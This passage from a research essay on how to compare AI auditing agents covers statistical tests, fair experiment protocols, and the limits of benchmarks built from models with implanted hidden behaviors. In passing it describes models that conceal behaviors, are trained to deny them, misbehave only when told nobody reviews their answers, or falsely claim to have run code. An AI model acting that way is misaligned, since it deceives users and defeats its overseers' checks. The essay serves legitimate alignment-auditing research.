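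Everything so far assumes that the researcher wants to know how the agents would do on new behaviors. If the question is only which agent does better on these particular 56 models, the behaviors and models are fixed, and only run-to-run noise counts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for language models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. They call performance on a benchmark's own questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider range of similar questions generalized accuracy. *New Report*, NIST's summary of their work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

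With 16 runs per model and the illustrative components, the 95% interval around A's lead is about ±4 points on the fixed benchmark and about ±8 points for new behaviors. A's 6-point lead (46% to 40%) would therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not for new behaviors, where the interval includes zero.

The narrower interval suits a developer checking that an update has not made the agent worse at finding behaviors it used to find. It would also suit a company that has to screen for a fixed list of behaviors. Wang's example of a fixed list is a driving test whose questions are all public. A claim that A is the better auditor needs the wider interval, and even that covers only behaviors similar to those in the benchmark. Miller's statistics treat the questions as a random sample from a hypothetical larger population, but AuditBench's 14 behaviors are not a random sample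 of the things that can go wrong with AI models.

### Which statistical test?

The simplest suitable test is a paired permutation test by behavior. For each behavior, it averages agent A's lead over agent B across models and runs. If the agents were equally good, each average lead would have been equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test therefore reverses the signs of these leads in every possible combination and counts how often their total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

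In an invented experiment, agents A and B each run 60 audits on each of six behaviors. A's success rate exceeds B's by 20, 15, 10, 5, 5 and −5 percentage points, which add up to 50. In a sign-flip test, the p-value is the share of the 2⁶ = 64 sign combinations whose total is at least that far from zero. Four combinations total 50 or more (all six differences positive, or only one of the 5s negative) and four total −50 or less, so the p-value is 8/64, or 0.125. A test that treated the 360 audits per agent as independent would give about 0.02 at success rates near 40%, and the researcher would wrongly report a significant result.

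Five behaviors give only 32 combinations, so p cannot be lower than 2/32, or 0.06, however many runs each agent gets. The fuzzing papers with three trials per fuzzer had the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 on average. It led by 0.300 on one task, so it was slightly behind on the other four combined. Running everything three times improved the estimate for each task but still left only five pairs to compare.

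A bootstrap by behavior gives a confidence interval for the average lead by drawing whole behaviors at random, with replacement, and recalculating the lead thousands of times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because the paraphrases of one question are not independent. But bootstrap intervals are often too narrow in small samples. In Arawjo's simulations, none of the bootstrap methods for paired yes/no data reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. The software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and AuditBench has only 14 behaviors.

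A hierarchical model makes better use of limited data by analyzing all the audits at once while keeping track of which ones belong together. A simple version predicts the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), as the sum of

- a constant,
- the effect of using A instead of B,
- the difficulty of the behavior,
- the difficulty of the individual target model, and
- a term that lets A's advantage differ between behaviors.

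The last term is essential if the result is supposed to apply to new behaviors. Keller and colleagues find that such models often give more precise estimates than simple averages but require more assumptions. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version for AI evaluations with this kind of nested structure. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework for assessing the judges' reliability while answering the main research question. With only 14 behaviors, though, any such model can estimate only roughly how much the lead varies, so a Bayesian result may depend noticeably on the researcher's starting assumptions.

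Hierarchical models can also show that two tools are about equally good, which a non-significant p-value cannot. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses one to compare two machine-learning classifiers over many data sets and estimate the probability that they are practically equivalent.

None of this requires new mathematics. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library for paired and clustered comparisons of language models and describes every method in it as decades old.

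### Giving both agents the same chance

A perfect analysis of an unfair experiment is still misleading. Most of the rules that fuzzing researchers learned apply here with small changes.

Both agents should run on the same underlying model. Otherwise one agent's lead may be due entirely to its newer language model, much as FuzzJIT's lead over Fuzzilli may have been due to the use of an outdated version of Fuzzilli. A stronger model might also make better use of a tool that a weaker one rarely uses, so the comparison is worth repeating on a second underlying model if there is money for it.

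The budget should count everything an agent uses, including tokens, tool calls, responses from the target model and work done in advance. AuditBench's token limit leaves out tool output, and the agents with Petri's transcripts also benefited from about 318 conversations per target model, of up to 15 turns each, run before the audit began. A user who audits each model once uses all of these resources in every audit.

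Both agents also need the same background information. The auditors in *Audit tools of the trade* all had 60 turns, but extra resources such as a codebase could still change their results.

Comparing agents at a single budget can favor the one that happens to suit that budget, so researchers should plot success against budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a paper on security agents, recommends calculating the results for smaller budgets from the same completed runs. A run counts as a success at 20 tool calls if it had succeeded by then. An auditing agent normally gives its ten guesses only at the end, so the experimenter has to copy the conversation at several points and ask each copy for its guesses while the original continues. This slightly underestimates an agent that would have worked differently if it had known its budget was small.

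The budget also matters when users can repeat an audit. Suppose A finds only the same 40% of behaviors in every run, while B finds each behavior in 40% of runs. Both have a 40% success rate, but over five independent runs B would find about 92% of the behaviors at least once, and A still only 40%. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of figure alongside the average. For audits the figure is optimistic, because someone still has to recognize the right answer among five lists of guesses.

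Developers usually tune their own agent more than its rival. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a prompt once each on 56 models, the best will score about 8 points above their average by luck alone, given the illustrative run-to-run noise. Both agents should therefore get the same number of revisions, and they should be tuned on behaviors that are not used in the comparison.

A clean test needs both models and behaviors that were not used in development. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 target models, but the six behaviors in those models also appear in 12 others. Excluding all 24 models leaves 32 models and eight behaviors for the test.

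Two more baselines help explain why one agent scores higher than another. The first is plain prompting: a script sends the target model a fixed list of questions, and a language model makes ten guesses from the answers. An agent that cannot beat this baseline gains nothing from investigating. The second is a copy of the new agent with its new component randomized. DARWIN's evolutionary rule failed this kind of test. If the new component is an interpretability tool, the copy could receive the tool's output for a different target model, which keeps the format and amount of text the same but makes the information useless.

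### Cost, and the case for fewer runs

Under AuditBench's limits, an agent can write up to 22 million tokens over 896 audits, and comparing two agents doubles that. However, one or two runs may be enough to detect a large improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical noise levels, it takes 36 runs to detect an improvement of one percentage point, nine runs for two points, and only one run for ten points.

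Each of their runs covers 500 tasks, so the standard deviation is only about 1.5 points. With the illustrative figures, one run on each of 56 target models has a standard deviation of √(0.16/56), or 5.3 points. By the same calculation, detecting a lead of 10 points takes about five runs per model, a lead of 20 points takes two, and a lead of 30 points takes one. Scaffolded text completion beat chat alone by 22.5 points, so AuditBench's 16 runs were far more than that comparison needed.

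The objection to extra runs holds, at least for large effects. Extra runs are still useful for measuring smaller effects, such as whether a tool helps on transcript-trained models. The objection doesn't apply to testing more behaviors, because a 30-point lead on five behaviors may reverse on the next five.

New behaviors are expensive because someone has to generate the training data, train the models and check them. Suppose each behavior has one target model, and creating that model costs as much as c pairs of audits (one audit by each agent). For a given budget, the most precise design uses about √(c × run variance/lead variance) runs of each agent per model. In the illustrative paired example, the run variance is 0.32 and the lead variance is 0.016 + 0.016 = 0.032, so the number of runs is √(10c). If a new model costs as much as ten pairs of audits, ten runs are best. If suitable models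 already exist, it is better to run each agent once on as many of them as possible. Other researchers can reuse the models, which is a good reason to spend more on them than a single comparison would justify.

A team can also start with a few runs and add more if the result is unclear, but it has to choose its stopping rule in advance. Testing after every batch and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 produces false positives much more than 5% of the time.

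### A protocol for one comparison

Suppose a team adds an interpretability tool to an existing agent, B, and wants to know whether the new agent, A, is a better auditor. The sample sizes below use the illustrative variance components, which the team should replace with estimates from a pilot.

1. **Write the plan down first.** Name the main measure (the share of audits with a correct guess), the smallest lead that matters (10 points), the test and the stopping rule. Publish the plan before running the main experiment.
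2. **Choose the target models.** Use AuditBench's six development behaviors for tuning and the pilot. For the final test, combine the other eight with 24 new ones, and use one document-trained and one transcript-trained model for each. Check that every model really shows its behavior. Add some models with nothing implanted, let the agents report that they found nothing, and count false alarms separately.
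3. **Equalize the conditions.** Give A and B the same underlying model, background information and limits on tokens, tool calls and responses from the target model. Allow each the same number of prompt revisions on the development behaviors, then freeze both.
4. **Run a pilot on the development behaviors.** Estimate the variance components and adjust the number of runs. Compare B with itself, which should show no difference, and with a version that has a tool known to help, which should show one. The earlier method that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts included both kinds of check.
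5. **Run the main experiment.** Audit each of the 64 test models eight times with A, B, plain prompting and a copy of A whose tool returns output for the wrong model. Mix the four in random order, in case a company changes a hosted model halfway through. This takes 2,048 audits, less than a fifth of AuditBench's total, and can detect a lead of A over B of about 10 points.
6. **Score the guesses blind.** Remove anything that reveals which agent wrote a list. At a minute per list, people could score all 1,024 lists from A and B in about 17 hours. If that is too much, use several judge models, have people score a random sample from each agent, and correct for the difference.
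7. **Analyze by behavior.** Calculate A's lead on each of the 32 behaviors and apply the permutation test to these 32 numbers. Use a hierarchical model for the confidence interval. Only if A beats B, test whether it also beats the copy with the wrong output. Otherwise the tool's information has not earned the credit.
8. **Interpret the interval as planned.** If the 95% interval lies entirely above zero, A is better on behaviors of this kind, though perhaps by less than 10 points. If the 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and 10, the agents are equivalent for practical purposes. Both can be true of a small but real lead. If neither is, the experiment has not settled the question.
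9. **Publish enough to check the result.** Include the lead on each behavior, the curves of success against budget, the cost, all prompts, and every transcript and verdict. Report the result for the fixed benchmark separately, and label it as such.

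## Do implanted behaviors and judge scores show how good an auditor is?

Even a well-run comparison shows only which agent is better at finding the faults in the benchmark. Fuzzers that could copy magic values did well on LAVA-M's artificial bugs, but this ability helped much less with real bugs. Implanted behaviors could mislead in the same way if an agent can detect traces of the training that implanted them without seeing the target model misbehave.

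### Traces of the training

Researchers usually implant a behavior by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models. Some had learned false facts about baking, for instance, and others gave risky financial advice. The method needs both the fine-tuned model and the original:

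1. Feed 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to both models.
2. Record their activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) at each of the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the difference over all passages.
4. Translate the average difference into words, or add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions.

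Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning, even though the web text was not. Minder and colleagues also added the difference to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model recommended high-growth stocks.

They then gave these results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and compared it with agents that could only chat. A grader model that knew the answer scored each agent's description from 1 to 5:

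| Agent | Prompts it could send | Found the broad aim of the training (2 or more) | Found specific details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that sent no prompts did twice as well as one that sent 50. On a benchmark made of these models, it would look like a far better auditor even though it had not investigated anything.

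This is a problem because real misbehavior probably doesn't leave the same traces. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. They think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by making text about cakes more likely in every context. To test this, they removed the average difference from the activations of three models. All three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

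Fine-tuning can leave equally simple traces in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tested this on AuditBench in a workshop paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. Suppose fine-tuning changes a table of weights by ΔW. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this change into simple pieces, from the largest to the smallest:

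ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is the size of a piece. The *stable rank*, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁², measures how much the first piece dominates. If the sizes are 10, 3 and 1, the stable rank is 110/100 = 1.1, so nearly all of the change is in one piece.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a blog post on the same method, reports stable ranks mostly between 1 and 2 for one AuditBench model. The post suggests the largest piece contains the implanted behavior and the smaller ones contain the training to deny it. If so, keeping only the largest piece should produce a model that reveals the behavior. In the experiment, GPT-5 read these models' answers to 15 general questions and made ten guesses at the behavior. It was right for 85–98% of the document-trained models but only 18–38% of the transcript-trained ones.

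The post presents its explanation as unverified and acknowledges that AuditBench suits the method because each model has only one hidden behavior. The model from the 2025 auditing game has 52 unwanted habits, and the largest piece alone revealed none of them. With three pieces, GPT-5 identified three habits and began to suspect that reward models were involved. The method could still help someone check a fine-tuned model from an untrusted source, since that person often has the original model too.

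Some traces are visible in ordinary chat. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) found that asking a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" was a good way to expose an implanted false fact. The question worked because of how the invented training documents were worded, and the paper advises against describing the fact as surprising in such documents. An agent that always asks this question would do well on models trained this way, much as a fuzzer with a dictionary did well on LAVA-M.

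### Do results carry over to other ways of implanting?

On AuditBench, the success of a tool depends heavily on how the researchers implanted the behavior. But the document-trained models may also just misbehave more often than the transcript-trained ones, which would make them easier to audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to rule this out. ("Model organism" is a common name for a model with an implanted behavior.)

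They implanted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 models, using seven training methods and two small base models. Within each group, they adjusted the training until the models showed the quirk about equally often, usually to within six percentage points. Then they tried to read the quirk from each model's activations with four interpretability tools.

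The results still varied widely, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to read depended on the quirk, the base model and the tool. Chance differences in training do not seem to explain this, because retraining the baking models with the examples in a different order changed little. But training the submarine models on examples of the same quirk from a different source made them harder to read.

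In some models, the researchers implanted the quirk by repeating a stage of the original chat training with the quirk worked into some of the examples, which is probably closer to how a real fault arises. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret. For other models they used distillation, in which a fresh model learns the quirk from the answers of a model that already has it. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41% of the time on the directly trained models but only 16% on the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this is because a distilled model learns from normal-looking answers, so it is never trained on the odd style of the original data.

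These models have only about a billion parameters, and no agent investigated them over several turns, so the size of the effect may differ in a full audit. Even so, evaluators would be unwise to conclude from one kind of implant that one tool is better than another.

#### Damage from training

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that change how easy it is to audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives the example of published models that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" when deciding whether to buy a car. Such a model may give no reasons when an auditor asks for them. The audit then fails because the model has partly lost the ability to explain itself, a problem that a normal model with the same hidden rule would not have.

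Wang and colleagues reviewed what 11 earlier projects had checked about their models with implanted behaviors. All had measured how often the behavior appears, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

They then trained medical models with one of three biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and ran three audits on each of 163 models. Whether damage helped or hurt the audits depended on the bias. An interpretability tool revealed less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability (a correlation of −0.40), but more about racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge (0.49). These are only correlations, but they suggest that one can't correct for damage by assuming it always makes audits easier.

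### Can better training solve the problem?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. One unrelated passage for every ten training examples already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, none of their agents averaged a score above 2 out of 5, though some models also learned the false facts less well.

This remedy has not worked reliably elsewhere. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of models, in which one model was trained with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in and the other without it. Mixing made the quirk clearly harder for the activation oracle to find in two pairs, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. The added data can also leave its own traces. After Wang and colleagues mixed in heavily formatted chat examples, 11.1% of the models' written reasoning contained bullet lists, compared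 with 1.5% for the original model.

Wang and colleagues prefer to move the finished model part of the way back toward the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights.

In one model with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the model's reasoning recovered toward their original levels. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to count as implanted.

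The best argument for implants is that without them there is usually no known answer to score against. Narrow implants are also sometimes realistic. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, urge caution about generalizing from them, but point out that companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data. They add that a future scheming model might show traces of scheming even in unrelated contexts.

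Sheshadri and colleagues vary the training so that results depend less on any one method. This helps, but AuditBench's four kinds of target model are a small sample, and all are narrow fine-tunes. Adding distilled models and models whose ordinary chat training includes the behavior would make the benchmark a better test.

Pairing each target model with a harmless twin would also help. For each of five behaviors, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a model that misbehaves only if its instructions say that nobody reviews its answers, and a twin that was trained on the same kinds of questions but always behaves well. An agent that has found the behavior would report only the first model, whereas an agent that detects only the subject of the training would report both.

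### What would a Magma for audits look like?

Magma puts past bugs back into current programs. The closest equivalent for audits would be a collection of models with misbehavior that nobody implanted. It would be easier to maintain than Magma, because researchers can keep an old open model unchanged instead of moving its faults into newer ones.

The limited-parameter study used two such behaviors. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, while two comparable models do not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says it has run code when it can't. Researchers at Transluce found the second behavior with a large automated search for prompts that make models act strangely. The same search found no prompts that made Qwen lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, so those two behaviors served as controls.

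The study's method trains the model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, rather than searching for prompts, and updates only a small random share of the adjustable weights. If the model already has the behavior, it should need less training to show it openly. When training updated 5% of those weights, Qwen's fabricated code execution reached 64% of the level that full training produced, compared with 0% for anger and hard drugs.

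This is encouraging because nobody had planted the behavior, so the method can't have relied on traces of an implant. But two behaviors are far too few to rank auditing tools. The controls are also uncertain, since a search that finds no angry answers doesn't prove that Qwen never gives any. And the method needs examples of the suspected behavior, whereas an auditing agent has to work out what to suspect.

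Real incidents are another possible source. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* reconstructed four steps of one, but a single incident can't show how an agent does in general.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which tests an automated tool that looks for mistakes in benchmarks rather than in models, shows what a larger set might look like. It scores the tool on 12 real defects in a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all 12. Some defects made a task impossible, and others caused correct solutions to fail. However, auditing found these 12 defects and may have missed others, so the score favors tools that find the same kinds of defect, just as Magma may favor fuzzers that resemble the ones that found its bugs.

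A set of real model misbehaviors would have the same bias, plus another that Magma doesn't have. An auditing agent's language model may have been trained on text about a famous case. If the agent then reports that Gemma gets distressed, that finding may come from a paper rather than from the audit. Researchers could reduce this problem by using cases that became public after the agent's model was trained, or by keeping some cases secret.

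### When the answer key is wrong or incomplete

A target model with an implanted behavior also has any faults the original model had. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove these, so an agent can report a real problem in Llama and get no credit for it. Running the agent on the original model as well would show which reports are unrelated to the implant. People could then check whether those reports are true before counting them as false alarms.

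It may also be unclear whether the implant worked. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that compare a fine-tuned model with its original. On a model trained to have a secret behavior, the agents found differences but not the intended one, and the post attributes this to the model rather than the agents. That may well be right, since some implants do fail. But if developers can decide that an implant failed after seeing a bad result, the test can't show that their agent is poor. So once an implant has passed an initial check, the result should count whether or not the agent finds the behavior.

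### Judge scores, flagged transcripts and scenarios tried

When an agent audits a real model, researchers have no list of known behaviors to check its findings against, so they have to measure something else. They could use the judge model's scores, the number of transcripts it flags as worrying, or the range of scenarios the agent tried. Hundreds of flagged transcripts may show the same behavior, just as many crashes may come from the same bug. The range of scenarios is more like code coverage, since an agent can create the right situation and still miss the behavior.

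Users want confirmed findings. A finding should count as confirmed only if someone other than the agent's developers has reproduced the behavior in new conversations, agreed that it is unwanted, and checked that the finding isn't a duplicate.

A proxy measure can rise along with confirmed findings and still pick the wrong agent. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of flagged transcripts and confirmed findings:

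| Agent | After 100 audits | After 400 audits | Final rank by flags | Final rank by confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 1 | 160 / 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 30 / 2 | 120 / 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 20 / 3 | 80 / 6 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 10 / 1 | 40 / 3 | 4 | 3 |

For every agent, more flags go with more findings. But the agent with the most flags is the worst of the four. The two final ranks differ by 3, 0, 2 and 1, so their Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 14/(4 × 15) = −0.4.

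With only four agents, this figure is very unstable, and even perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in 24. AuditBench's 13 sets of tools would allow a better test. Researchers could rank them by a proxy on half of the behaviors and by successful audits on the other half, as Madadi and colleagues did with fuzzers. The proxy might do better than expected, since coverage predicted fuzzers' bug rankings well when bugs were rare.

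#### How far can one trust the judge?

Minder and colleagues had three grader models score their agents' descriptions, three times each, and found no clear difference between the graders. This is reassuring for benchmarks with implants, where the grader is given the right answer and detailed scoring rules, but less so for judges without an answer key, given how much Messing's results depended on the choice of judge. Graders could also agree with each other but not with people, because language models may share the same mistakes.

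Judges can also give credit for coincidences. Szablewski and colleagues measured how many of the words read from a model's activations related to its quirk. To see how often a judge would find a connection by chance, they applied each quirk's judge to models with other quirks, such as looking for Italian food in the submarine models. Many results from the logit lens, one of the word-reading tools, were no higher than this chance level.

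The same check would take little extra work for auditing agents. After an experiment on AuditBench, the judge could score each list of ten guesses against a behavior the model does not have. An agent that always includes "agrees too readily with users" in its list would match several of the 14 behaviors without investigating anything. If agent A succeeds in 46% of audits and agent B in 40%, but A's lists also match a wrong behavior 15% of the time and B's only 2%, A's lead may come from vaguer guesses.

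### Where the comparison with fuzzing breaks down

An input that crashes a program will usually crash it again when rerun, but a model misbehaves only with some probability. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 conversations of some kind, an audit of 1,000 such conversations has a 37% chance of containing no misbehavior. In a product with a million such conversations a day, the misbehavior would occur about a thousand times daily. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), which presents a tool for finding rare failures, also notes that ordinary users run into problems that testers hardly ever see.

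An audit that finds no misbehavior therefore only puts an upper limit on how often it occurs. If *n* independent conversations contain no misbehavior, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations. This limit applies to real use only if the conversations resemble it. Auditing agents deliberately create unusual situations, so the rate they observe may be far higher or lower than the rate users will experience.

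Whether a model's behavior is wrong is also a matter of judgment, whereas a program that writes past the end of its memory clearly has a bug. AuditBench's 14 behaviors include flattering users in a "sensible and appropriate way" and withholding information from people who might harm animals. Two reviewers can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it should have done it. It helps to have them answer these two questions separately, so that disagreement about values isn't mistaken for an error by the agent.

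A model may behave differently if something in the conversation suggests a test, whereas an ordinary program runs the same code whether an input comes from a fuzzer or a user. In the limited-parameter study, the models with harmless twins simulate this by misbehaving only when told that nobody is checking. The researchers tried ten standard tricks for exposing hidden behavior and collected 100 answers from each model for each trick. The tricks exposed misbehavior equally often in the misbehaving models and their twins, so they could not tell the two apart, and more runs would not have helped.

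Finally, there is no agreed way to count distinct behaviors. Klees and colleagues could treat two crashes as one bug if a single minimal fix stopped both, but retraining a model usually changes many behaviors at once. The model from the 2025 game has 52 habits with one underlying objective. An agent that lists 16 of the habits but misses the objective could be credited with 16 findings or none. Flattery and deference to users could be two behaviors or two forms of the same one. Comparing two agents therefore requires one person to merge both lists of findings by the same rule, without knowing which agent wrote which report.
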